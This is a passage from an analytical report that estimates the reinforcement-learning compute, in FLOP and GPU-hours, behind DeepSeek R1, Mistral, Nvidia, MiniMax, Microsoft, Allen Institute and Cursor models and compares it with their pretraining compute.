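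Dividing the recomputed total by the 16-bit ceiling gives the implied utilization. At a mean length of 8,000 tokens, utilization is 3.5 percent with a coefficient of 8 and 4.4 percent with a coefficient of 10. Over the lengths in the table above, it ranges from 1.7 to 8.7 percent. Epoch's analysis of research spending assumes 5 to 20 percent for RL and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, so R1-Zero's utilization is probably at or just below the bottom of the RL range.

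DeepSeek tried to keep its GPUs busy. Guo and colleagues describe a system that predicts several tokens ahead to finish the longest answers sooner, and checks answers and runs code while the GPUs do other work. But generation, the reference model's pass and the update take turns on the same GPUs, and after each one the software moves the model out of GPU memory to make room for the next.

The batches were also small. If DeepSeek started all 8,192 outputs of a round at once, there were 16 per processor. V3's mixture-of-experts design makes this worse because it sends each token to 8 of 256 specialized parts. Each part handles one token in 32 on average, so each time its parameters are read from memory, they are used for far fewer tokens.

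A rough calculation suggests that waiting for long answers took much of the time. The 650 rounds averaged about 18 minutes each. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, an answer of the maximum length takes 11 minutes under the first limit and 22 under the second. If every round had one such answer, generation would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours. The true speed could have been higher or lower, but the published settings and GPU-hours are at least consistent with each other.

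### Why the dollar estimate was closer

Epoch's cost estimate had two large errors that partly cancelled out. It overestimated both the arithmetic and how much arithmetic each GPU-hour would deliver. The comparison below uses a mean length of 8,000 tokens and a coefficient of 8. The GPU-hours in Epoch's column follow from its FLOP estimate and V3's pretraining speed.

| Quantity for R1-Zero | Epoch's estimate | From DeepSeek's figures | Ratio |
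|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute in FLOP | 6.1e23 | 1.3e22 | 48 |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.2e18 | 1.2e17 | 10 |
| GPU-hours | about 490,000 | 101,000 | 4.8 |
| Cost at $2 per hour | about $1 million | $202,000 | 4.8 |

A different mean length would change the first two ratios but not the last two, because DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours directly.

The two errors are probably connected. With fewer rollouts in each round, the model generates fewer tokens, but the round still lasts until the longest answer is finished, so GPU-hours fall less than FLOP and utilization drops. An outsider who assumes too many rollouts will often overestimate utilization too, by using a figure typical of full batches.

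DeepSeek's prices were a poor guide to the cost of the run for a similar reason. Epoch expected generation to cost at most $1.10 per million tokens. At a mean response length of 8,000 tokens, R1-Zero's run cost about $4.70 per million tokens, including the updates. A company that serves many customers can keep its batches full around the clock, but DeepSeek's RL run had to finish one round before starting the next.

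Epoch also considered whether low utilization could make RL cost as much as pretraining, but this would have required utilization of about 5 percent, which it dismissed as unrealistic. R1-Zero reached only about 2 percent, measured against the same 8-bit peak that Epoch used. RL still cost much less than pretraining, as Epoch had concluded, because the run needed much less arithmetic than Epoch had estimated.

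Epoch kept its estimate at $1 million for the whole path from V3 to R1, including the later RL and fine-tuning, and thought this was about equally likely to be too high or too low. DeepSeek later reported a total of $294,000. In mid-November 2025, two months after the *Nature* paper, Epoch's article still gave the original estimate without a correction.

### R1's RL-to-pretraining ratio

R1 had two RL stages. Guo and colleagues report that the second ran for 1,700 steps, and that only the last 400 used general instructions and rewards based on human preferences. They don't give the length of the first stage. If the 80 hours DeepSeek reports for R1 were all RL, and each step took as long as it did for R1-Zero, the two stages together had about 4,200 steps.

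The FLOP ratio for R1-Zero comes from the token count, but the ratio for R1 has to come from the GPU-hours, assuming the same amount of arithmetic per GPU-hour as in R1-Zero's run. The denominators are V3's pretraining totals, 3.3e24 FLOP and 2.664 million GPU-hours.

| RL included | Ratio in FLOP | Ratio in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's run | 0.4–0.5% | 3.8% |
| R1's two stages | 0.15–0.2% | 1.5% |
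| Both | 0.5–0.7% | 5.3% |

The low end of each FLOP range uses a coefficient of 8 and the high end uses 10, both with a mean length of 8,000 tokens. The second row covers only R1's own RL compute, and the third adds the R1-Zero run that R1 depended on. For both rows, the ratio is eight to ten times as high in GPU-hours as in FLOP.

R1's own figures are less certain because DeepSeek doesn't say whether its 41,000 GPU-hours include fine-tuning. Two or three passes over the 800,000 fine-tuning examples take about 2e21 to 3e21 FLOP, roughly half of the arithmetic in R1's two RL stages, but would need only about 2,000 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed. If the 41,000 hours include fine-tuning, the GPU-hour ratio changes little, and the FLOP estimate for the RL stages, which was scaled from those hours, falls by only about 5 percent.

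### What the $294,000 leaves out

The figure became news because it was so low. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared it with the much higher figures reported for American models. The $294,000 covers only the work that turned an existing base model, V3, into R1. Pretraining V3 cost another $5.3 million at the same rental price, so the $294,000 is about 5 percent of the total.

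The table omits the small-scale trials, any failed full-size runs, and the six smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's data. It also doesn't list separately what DeepSeek spent on the two reward models or on the human annotators who rewrote and checked some of the examples. The $2 per hour is an assumed rental price for the GPUs, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its own hardware or staff.

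The omissions matter less for estimates of RL compute than for the total cost, because R1-Zero and R1 are listed separately. Anyone using R1 as an anchor for o1 can start from 142,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together, or 41,000 for R1 alone. The corresponding estimates are roughly 2e22 and 5e21 FLOP, but they still depend on a mean response length that DeepSeek has published only as a curve.

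## Reinforcement-learning budgets in other published recipes

R1 would be a more reliable basis for estimates if other developers had reported similar RL budgets. Several have published some of the information needed for a comparison, but rarely as much as DeepSeek did. One gives the settings of its RL run but not its length, and another gives GPU-hours but no step count.

### Magistral and Ministral 3: a method without a budget

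*Magistral* (June 2025) describes the French developer Mistral's first reasoning models. Mistral trained the larger model, Magistral Medium, with RL alone, using no examples from an existing reasoning model. The share of 2024 AIME problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 26.8 to 73.6 percent. Mistral trained the smaller model, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small, on Medium's solutions before applying RL.

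Mistral reports using GRPO without a reference model, so the coefficient is 8. The training set had 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, all with answers that software could check. During Medium's training, Mistral raised the length at which a penalty for long answers begins from 16k tokens to 24k and then 32k. Longer answers take up more GPU memory during generation, so Mistral also cut the batch from 8k completions to 4k and then 2k.

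The report gives no step count or GPU-hours for either final run, and no parameter count for Medium. An outsider can therefore only work out a rough limit for a single step, and only for Small, which Mistral trained on 2,048 completions at a time with the penalty starting at 32k tokens:

tokens per step = 2,048 × 32,768 ≈ 67 million

RL compute per step = 67 million × 24 billion × 8 ≈ 1.3e19 FLOP

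The actual figure can exceed this limit. Answers can run past 32k tokens, up to a higher cutoff that Mistral doesn't state. Mistral also discards uninformative groups, so the model generates more completions than the 2,048 in the update.

Most answers were probably far shorter than the limit, though. When Mistral studied how reward grows with length in an RL-only version of Small, it fitted the trend to mean lengths between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, a step takes about 3e18 FLOP. A run of 500 steps would take 1.6e21 FLOP and a run of 5,000 steps 1.6e22, and nothing in the recipe suggests which is more likely. The number of steps can't be worked out from the size of the training set, because Mistral doesn't say how many times it went through the problems.

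For Medium, even the token limit is easy to overestimate. If the batch and length changes happened together, the limit per step fell from 134 million tokens at the start to 67 million at the end. Combining the largest batch with the longest length would give 268 million, two to four times too high.

Mistral also generated many answers to select its training problems. It first had an older model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times, and removed problems that were too easy or too hard. It then trained a 24-billion-parameter model with RL just to repeat this grading on the original collection, which had about 500,000 problems after Mistral removed those in unsuitable formats. The second grading alone produced at least 8 million answers, more than the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's whole run. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them took about 2e21 FLOP. The compute used to prepare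 the problems isn't part of the final RL run, but it could be as large as that run's compute.

Mistral reused the recipe for *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It raised the maximum answer length from 32k to 80k tokens after noticing that the lower limit cut off a fair number of answers during RL. It also added a second RL stage, in which another language model grades general conversation against a list of criteria. The account of these stages again includes no step count or GPU-hours.

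### Llama-Nemotron Ultra and MiniMax-M1: GPU-hours

*Llama-Nemotron* (Nvidia, 2025) gives the hardware time used for RL but not the number of training rounds. The largest model in the family, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, has 253 billion parameters and is derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia first fine-tuned it on reasoning examples generated by R1, then ran RL on science questions. The RL run took about 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly ten days on 576 processors. Each round used 72 questions, with 16 responses to each, and Nvidia stopped when the results levelled off.

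Epoch AI converted the hours to FLOP by assuming 30 percent utilization:

140,000 × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5e23 FLOP

That is 0.4 percent of the 4e25 FLOP that Epoch gives for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia's figures suggest that utilization was much lower.

Nvidia reports a peak generation speed of 32 tokens per second per GPU per prompt. It ran 72 copies of the model on eight GPUs each, or one copy per question. If each GPU produced 32 tokens per second for all 140,000 hours, the model would have written 1.6e10 tokens, and a coefficient of 8 gives 3.3e22 FLOP. If the speed instead refers to each of the 16 responses, both numbers double, which brings the compute to 6.5e22 FLOP. A reference model would add another quarter to the compute. Even 6.5e22 FLOP is less than half of Epoch's estimate, and it assumes that the GPUs generated at peak speed the whole time, without stopping for updates.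 Actual utilization was therefore probably well below the 13 percent that this total implies.

An even larger error could come from Nvidia's statement in the report that its final configuration achieved "> 90% utilization of the GPUs". The passage is about fitting the model into memory, so the figure almost certainly doesn't describe arithmetic speed. Putting 90 percent into the formula would give 4.5e23 FLOP.

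The Chinese developer MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that its full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each, close to the $2 that DeepSeek assumes. DeepSeek also used 512 H800s to train R1-Zero, but for about eight days.

M1 has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion for each token. The GPU-hours give these totals:

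| Assumed utilization | RL compute for M1 |
|---|---|
| 3.5%, as in R1-Zero's run | 3.2e22 FLOP |
| 10% | 9.2e22 FLOP |
| 20% | 1.8e23 FLOP |

M1's design complicates the comparison with R1. Seven of every eight layers use a form of attention that takes less compute, and MiniMax calculates that M1 needs a quarter of R1's FLOP to write an answer of 100,000 tokens. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, MiniMax's new RL algorithm also matched an earlier method, DAPO, with half the training steps. M1 may therefore have learned more per FLOP than R1-Zero did.

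Before the RL stage, MiniMax continued pretraining an existing model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, this took 2.1e24 FLOP, so M1's RL compute was between 1.5 and 9 percent of the compute for continued pretraining. The ratio to all of M1's pretraining compute is lower, because that total also includes the original training of MiniMax-Text-01.

We can estimate the ratio of RL to pretraining in GPU-hours from V3's pretraining speed, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives as 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, adjusted for M1's larger number of active parameters, 7.5 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 million hours, and RL would come to 15 percent of that. This is again an upper bound, unless MiniMax pretrained more efficiently than DeepSeek.

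### Phi-4-reasoning-plus: 90 steps of RL

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a much smaller RL run at Microsoft. It covers two 14-billion-parameter models. Microsoft made the first, Phi-4-reasoning, by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, with no RL. It then trained that model briefly with RL on mathematics problems to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Microsoft released the version with the best AIME score, which came after 90 RL steps, and found no further gains from more training.

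Each step had 64 problems with 8 answers each. The report calls 64 the "global batch size", the kind of phrase that caused trouble in the estimate for R1-Zero. Here Microsoft also says that the 90 steps covered about 6,000 problems, and 90 × 64 is 5,760, so the 64 must count problems. Epoch AI read a mean length of about 10,000 tokens off a graph and multiplied:

tokens = 90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million

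RL compute = 6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4e19 FLOP

This estimate uses the pretraining coefficient. Microsoft's recipe has a reference model, so the fuller coefficient is 10, which gives a total of about 6e19 FLOP. By Epoch's estimate, that is still less than 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining compute.

Microsoft's fine-tuning on 16 billion tokens took about 1.3e21 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, at least 20 times as much as the RL. That excludes the compute OpenAI used to train o3-mini and the compute used to generate o3-mini's solutions. The RL stage raised the AIME score by more than 10 points, but the model had already learned most of its reasoning ability from a teacher model.

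### Olmo 3: a pipeline measured stage by stage

The most complete accounting comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models' weights, data and code. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the development of Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in a Think version, which reasons at length, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both versions share pretraining and a first round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

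The study is mainly about environmental impact. Morrison and colleagues recorded each GPU's power draw more than once a second, then multiplied it by about 2.1 to account for the rest of the server and the datacentre. They also list the GPU-hours for every stage, separating the final runs from earlier experiments and failed runs.

In total, RL took 1.4 million H100-hours, or 17 percent of the 8.3 million used for the whole family. These figures exclude another 4.9 million hours on AMD processors, which the institute used to generate training data and to filter out RL problems that were too easy.

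The 17 percent includes development, so it is not RL's share of the compute used to train the final models. The four final RL runs took 115,000 of the 1.4 million hours, and development took the rest. Across the family, the final RL runs took 9 percent as many GPU-hours as the final pretraining runs. With development included in both stages, the ratio is 35 percent, because developing the RL stage took many more attempts. The institute used about 11 GPU-hours on RL experiments for every GPU-hour in a final RL run, compared with about two for pretraining.

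The final run for the 32-billion-parameter Think model best matches the other runs. Morrison and colleagues report that its updates covered about 18.7 billion tokens, so its FLOP can be calculated too. The last row uses a coefficient of 8 for RL and the six-FLOP rule for pretraining on 6 trillion tokens.

| Measure | Pretraining | Final RL run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours (reported) | 1,050,287 | 95,900 | 9.1% |
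| Datacentre energy in kWh (reported) | 1,422,705 | 97,965 | 6.9% |
| FLOP (derived) | 1.2e24 | 4.8e21 | 0.4% |

The ratio is 22 times as high in GPU-hours as in FLOP because pretraining ran at about 30 percent utilization and the RL run at only 1.4 percent. The institute used an asynchronous system, but generation took about eight times as long as the matching update, and the updating GPUs sat idle about 75 percent of the time.

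The GPUs generating tokens drew around 600 watts each, nearly as much as in pretraining. But they reached only about 0.5 percent of their peak arithmetic speed if the model generated just the tokens used in the updates, or 1 percent if it generated twice as many. Reading parameters and caches from memory also takes power, so a company's electricity use would be a poor guide to its RL compute in FLOP.

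The Think version's RL updates processed 33 times as many tokens as those of the Instruct version of the same model, because its answers were longer and its RL ran for more steps. Think-specific post-training, which is almost entirely RL, used 17 times as much energy as the corresponding stages for Instruct.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: a ratio without a total

In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2, a descendant of V3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes results comparable to GPT-5's on reasoning benchmarks to a larger computational budget. DeepSeek puts the post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining, compared with about 5 percent, measured in GPU-hours, for R1-Zero and R1 together.

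This percentage is hard to turn into a total because post-training covers more than RL and "cost" could mean GPU-hours or FLOP. If it means GPU-hours and the denominator is V3's original pretraining, V3.2's post-training took more than 266,000 hours, nearly twice as many as R1-Zero and R1 combined. At R1-Zero's efficiency, that would be about 3e22 FLOP. If DeepSeek compared FLOP instead, the total is above 3e23, about ten times as much.

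DeepSeek attributes V3.2's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" than leading closed models such as Gemini 3.0 Pro. The comparison covers all training, so it doesn't show how far apart the RL budgets are.

### The budgets side by side

The table marks each figure as reported by the developer or derived from what the developer published. R1-Zero's row uses a mean answer length of 8,000 tokens.

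| Developer and model | Date | Active parameters | Disclosed | RL compute | RL-to-pretraining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | 37 billion | Settings, GPU-hours | 101,000 H800-hours (reported); 1.3e22 FLOP (derived) | 3.8% in GPU-hours, 0.4–0.5% in FLOP (derived) |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Apr 2025 | 14 billion | Steps, batch size, graph of lengths | 4e19–6e19 FLOP (derived) | Below 0.01% in FLOP (derived) |
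| Nvidia, Llama-Nemotron Ultra | May 2025 | 253 billion | GPU-hours, batch size, peak speed | 140,000 H100-hours (reported); 1.5e23 FLOP by Epoch's method, probably below 7e22 (derived) | At most 0.4% in FLOP (derived) |
| Mistral, Magistral Small | Jun 2025 | 24 billion | Batch size, length limit, number of problems | No total; roughly 1.3e19 FLOP per step at the length limit (derived) | Unknown |
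| MiniMax, M1 | Jun 2025 | 45.9 billion | Processors, duration, cost | 258,000 H800-hours (derived); 3e22–1.8e23 FLOP (derived) | Below 15% in GPU-hours, below 9% in FLOP (derived) |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 32B Think | 2025, measured 2026 | 32 billion | GPU-hours, energy and tokens by stage | 95,900 H100-hours (reported); 4.8e21 FLOP (derived) | 9.1% in GPU-hours, 0.4% in FLOP (derived) |
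| DeepSeek, V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 37 billion | Ratio for all post-training | No total; above 266,000 H800-hours if the ratio is in GPU-hours (derived) | Above 10% for all post-training, unit unclear (reported) |
| Mistral, Ministral 3 | Jan 2026 | 3, 8 and 14 billion | Recipe, length limit | No total | Unknown |

Among the four runs with known GPU-hours, the totals are within a factor of three of each other. The FLOP estimates vary more, partly because the models differ in size and partly because nobody outside Nvidia and MiniMax knows the utilization for two of the runs.

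### Why the budgets differ

Model size explains some of the spread, but less than one might expect. R1-Zero has 2.6 times as many active parameters as Phi-4-reasoning-plus and generated roughly 90 times as many tokens. Llama-Nemotron Ultra is almost seven times as large as R1-Zero but probably generated fewer tokens, which partly offset the difference in size.

The number of tokens used in RL depends heavily on the model's earlier training. Microsoft and Nvidia both started from models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. Nvidia found that this fine-tuning alone brought Ultra close to R1 but not past it, and used RL to go further. Nvidia skipped reasoning RL for its smaller models because early trials gave worse results than distillation.

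Mistral tested the same substitution on its 24-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's solutions brought the AIME score to 65.4 percent, RL without those solutions brought it to 65.8, and doing both brought it to 70.7. *Magistral* disputes the view that small models gain little from RL, but its results also show that a model with no RL of its own can match one trained with a lot of it, and the student's budget doesn't include the teacher's RL compute.

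Epoch AI doubts that the Nvidia and Microsoft figures are informative about o1 or o3, the models that advanced the frontier. OpenAI had no stronger public reasoning model to copy when it trained o1. R1-Zero and Magistral Medium are closer parallels because they started without examples from a stronger reasoning model, but of the two, only R1-Zero has a known budget.

Distillation can also distort the RL-to-pretraining ratio by reducing pretraining compute. Mistral made the Ministral 3 base models by pruning a larger model and training the result on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. Mistral contrasts this with Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. If two models of the same size received identical RL, but one was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 36 trillion, the first would have a ratio 12 times as high.

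Longer tasks raise the budget by adding tokens to each rollout. The two versions of Olmo 3 offer a fairly clean comparison because they share a base model, though the Think version also trained for more steps. Limits on rollout length have risen too, from 32k tokens early in R1-Zero's run to 80k for M1 and Ministral 3.

Agentic work should increase the compute further. MiniMax included real software-engineering problems, and DeepSeek generated agent tasks on a large scale for V3.2. These two developers also have the largest budgets in GPU-hours, if DeepSeek's ratio is in that unit. But neither separates agent training from the rest, so this only suggests that agentic work raised their budgets. Morrison and colleagues expect tool use to multiply the tokens per rollout, potentially by orders of magnitude, but Olmo 3 doesn't test that prediction.

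### Which developers publish

The published budgets are modest in absolute terms, with the four runs with known hours costing between about $190,000 and $520,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. They are less modest relative to pretraining. RL took 9 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining for Olmo 3 32B Think, and post-training took more than 10 percent as many for V3.2. For V3, a year earlier, post-training took 0.2 percent as many, not counting the RL used to train its teacher.

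Most of these figures are from 2025, so they can't establish how much RL went into the largest open models of 2026. The sample is also unlikely to represent the industry, because it includes only developers who chose to publish, and several of them had a reason to advertise a low number. MiniMax presents efficiency as one of M1's main achievements and reports in the abstract that RL took "only three weeks" and cost "just" $534,700. A company that had spent a hundred times as much to stay ahead would have more reason to keep the amount from its competitors.

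Most developers report only the final run, which biases the figures in the same direction. If MiniMax needed as much RL development per final GPU-hour as the Allen Institute did, its RL total would be over 3 million GPU-hours, not 258,000. That multiplier comes from one research institute, so it may not apply to a company with a product to ship.

There is some pressure the other way, because RL has become a selling point and a developer may want to show that it has scaled up. DeepSeek's 10 percent figure for V3.2 could be an example. But a high ratio of RL to pretraining compute doesn't prove a high RL total, since the pretraining compute can be small. On balance, the published budgets are probably lower than those of the leading closed developers, by an amount that can't be determined from the open reports.

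These budgets also support a weaker lower bound for closed models than they once seemed to. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude below the largest training runs, which exceeded 1e26 FLOP. Its evidence was that R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used more than 1e23 FLOP for reasoning training. Later figures put R1-Zero's run, and probably Ultra's, below that level. M1's run could have exceeded 1e23 FLOP only if MiniMax kept its processors about three times as busy as DeepSeek did.

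## Cursor's Composer models and the share of compute spent after pretraining

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, has published no FLOP, GPU-hours or token counts for the RL of its Composer models, which write and edit software as agents. It has said roughly how each model's compute divides between the base model and later training. For two of the three models, the base is public and anyone can count its pretraining, which turns the share into an absolute figure:

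later compute = base compute × share / (1 − share)

If training after pretraining took 50 percent of the total compute, it used as much as pretraining did. At 75 percent it used three times as much, and at 90 percent nine times, so a difference of a few percentage points changes the ratio a lot near the top of the range.

### Composer 1.5: a ratio without a base

Cursor made Composer 1.5 by "scaling reinforcement learning 20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Among the open recipes, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, at somewhat over 10 percent.

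If nearly all of this post-training was RL, and "20x further" means 20 times as much, then Composer 1's RL already used at least 5 percent as much compute as pretraining. This share is close to the ratios other developers reported in 2025.

Cursor did not name the base model in the announcement or in its later technical report on Composer 2, so there is no absolute figure for post-training compute. The lower bound would be 3.3e24 FLOP if the base model used as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3, and 3.3e23 FLOP if it used a tenth as much.

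### Composer 2: the base comes to light

When Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, it again did not name the base model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a user intercepted the editor's traffic and found a model identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection and said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 was spent on the base model and the rest on Cursor's own training.

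Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger may have been giving the same ratio when he wrote that Cursor had continued pretraining the base model and added "high-compute RL (a 4x scale-up)". If he was comparing total compute with the base model's, this matches Robinson's figure of one quarter. But he could also have meant four times the RL compute of Composer 1.5.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor continued its pretraining on a mix of data dominated by code, mostly in sequences of 32,000 tokens, then in longer ones of up to 256,000, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It then ran RL with several rollouts for each coding task, using no task twice. The report doesn't give the number of tokens used in the continued pretraining, or the number of RL steps,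 rollouts per task or processors, so Robinson's figure of a quarter can't be checked against the recipe.

### What 85 percent would mean in FLOP

Cursor disclosed a higher share for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 on the same Kimi checkpoint. In a chart caption in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor wrote that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL". "Additional training" presumably means continued pretraining, so people who cite 85% as the RL share overstate it. The caption also gives no unit for compute.

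The base compute is easy to undercount. Moonshot's Kimi team says it trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion text and visual tokens, but it started from an earlier model, K2. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, report that Moonshot had pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Nvidia's page on K2.5 confirms that the newer training came on top of K2's base model. The two counts therefore add up:

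base compute = 6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9e24 FLOP

later compute = 5.9e24 × 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 3.3e25 FLOP

That is about 2,500 times the estimate for R1-Zero's RL run. For Composer 2, a share of three quarters gives 1.8e25 FLOP.

Some smaller additions to the base hardly change this. Notes on *Kimi K2.5* list another 700 billion tokens of long-context training, which would add about 2 percent. Moonshot's own RL may also belong in the base, since *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the released checkpoint was already post-trained. If that post-training took 10 percent as much compute as pretraining, the estimate for Cursor's later training would rise by 10 percent.

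The compute Cursor counted and the unit it used matter far more. The GPU-hour rows below assume that Cursor performed fewer operations per GPU-hour than Moonshot did, as R1-Zero's low utilization in RL would suggest.

| Reading of the 85 percent | Base compute | Later compute |
|---|---|---|
| Share of FLOP, both stages of Kimi's pretraining | 5.9e24 FLOP | 3.3e25 FLOP |
| Share of FLOP, only K2.5's 15 trillion tokens | 2.9e24 FLOP | 1.6e25 FLOP |
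| Share of GPU-hours, a third as much arithmetic per hour | 5.9e24 FLOP | 1.1e25 FLOP |
| Share of GPU-hours, a tenth as much arithmetic per hour | 5.9e24 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP |

In the last row, the same 85 percent of GPU-hours is only 36 percent of the FLOP.

Different hardware could shift the figure in the opposite direction. Lockwood, in *Kimi K2.5*, quotes Moonshot's statement that it trained the model on H800s. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's newer and faster B300s and did some of the arithmetic in 4-bit and 8-bit formats. An hour on a B300 could deliver more arithmetic than an hour on an H800, even at lower utilization. Cursor may have converted everything to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, but it hasn't said so.

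### How much of the share could be RL

Continued pretraining alone is unlikely to explain the 85 percent if that share is measured in FLOP. Even if Cursor had trained on another 30.5 trillion tokens, as many as Moonshot used for K2 and K2.5 together, that would take up another 15 percent of the total and leave 70 percent for everything else. A code-heavy dataset of that size seems improbable, so most of the later compute would have to be for RL or preparing RL tasks.

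That preparation may be substantial. Cursor uses earlier Composer models to set up the environments in which new ones train, and says Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model being trained has to rebuild it. If Cursor counts the compute used to generate synthetic tasks, the RL run's own share is lower.

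The number of synthetic tasks is a poor guide to compute. If the two disclosed shares use the same unit, Composer 2.5's later training took only about 1.9 times as much compute as Composer 2's.

Moonshot's technical report on K2.5 is dated 2 February, 45 days before Cursor launched Composer 2. To use 1.8e25 FLOP on Composer 2 in that time, Cursor would have needed about 15,000 H100s running continuously at 30 percent utilization, or 45,000 at 10 percent. It would have needed fewer B300s. At $2 per H100-hour, the cost would be $33 million to $98 million. That is a lot to spend on one coding model, but plausible for a company that VentureBeat reports was worth $29.3 billion.

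The implied number of rollouts is harder to believe. If all of the 1.8e25 FLOP went into RL at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, Composer 2 processed 69 trillion tokens. Cursor says Composer 2.5's rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens each, Composer 2 would have needed 340 million rollouts. With 16 rollouts per task, as for R1-Zero, it would have needed 21 million different coding tasks.

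The intercepted identifier contained "s515", which could mean that Cursor released the model from step 515. In that case, each step would have had about 670,000 rollouts, compared with 512 per step for R1-Zero.

This is more plausible than it looks, for two reasons. Cursor's platform for running code can handle hundreds of thousands of isolated environments per cluster, which is about the scale required. The formula also leaves out attention compute, which would exceed the parameter compute at this length because Kimi K2.5 uses the same arithmetic-heavy type of attention as DeepSeek-V3. The real number of rollouts could therefore be several times lower for the same FLOP.

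The estimate of 3.3e25 FLOP for Composer 2.5 is possible, but it depends on one reading of a chart caption. A share measured in GPU-hours or money would be easier to reconcile with the recipe. Even the 3.3e24 FLOP in the table's last row is 18 times the highest estimate for MiniMax-M1's RL run, though only the Composer figure includes continued pretraining.

### What the extra training bought

Composer 1 and 1.5 give the cleanest comparison because they share a pretrained model. With 20 times as much RL, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 percent on CursorBench, Cursor's own set of programming tasks, up from 38.0 percent for Composer 1. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 40.0 to 47.9 percent. Cursor also taught Composer 1.5 to summarize its own progress when it ran out of context, so RL scale wasn't the only change.

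Composer 2 can be compared with its base:

| Benchmark, in Cursor's test setup | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% |

Composer's gain is largest on CursorBench, which is also the least neutral benchmark. Cursor built it from its own engineers' work and trained Composer with the same tools that it uses in the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repairs, Moonshot reports 73.0 percent for K2.5 in its own setup. Compared with that score, Composer would show almost no improvement.

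Some of the gain also comes from continued pretraining. Cursor tested this on a smaller Qwen model by continuing its pretraining at three levels of compute and then running the same RL each time. The versions that predicted code better after the supervised stages also earned higher rewards in RL. An outsider can't tell how much Composer 2 would have improved without continued pretraining or without RL.

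Independent tests support the claim that Composer 2.5 is a good coding model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its developer's own coding tool and at a high reasoning setting. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7. A developer can therefore use more compute after pretraining than during it, with a large part of that going to RL, and get a product that competes with the leading closed models at coding.

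### Why the share doesn't carry over to OpenAI or Anthropic

Moonshot had already paid to pretrain Kimi, so Cursor did not have to cut RL spending to pay for pretraining. A laboratory that trains its own base model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, has to divide one budget between the two stages. If that budget grows, the laboratory can pretrain a larger model, whereas Cursor had to choose from the open models that suited it. Besides Kimi, it considered GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

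The share therefore depends heavily on how much compute was used to pretrain the base model. If a laboratory applied the same 3.3e25 FLOP of later training to a model pretrained with 1e26 FLOP, that training would be 25 percent of the total instead of 85 percent. The absolute amount is a slightly better guide to other laboratories than the percentage, because a smaller company could afford and use that much. But it isn't a lower bound for OpenAI or Anthropic, which might choose to use less compute for RL on any particular model.

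Specialization is another difference, and its effect is less clear. Cursor could train almost entirely on programming, where tests often make rewards easy to compute, and accept weaker results elsewhere. A general-purpose model needs RL in many more fields, which could raise its RL compute. But answers in many of those fields are harder to score, and a developer may run out of useful tasks sooner.

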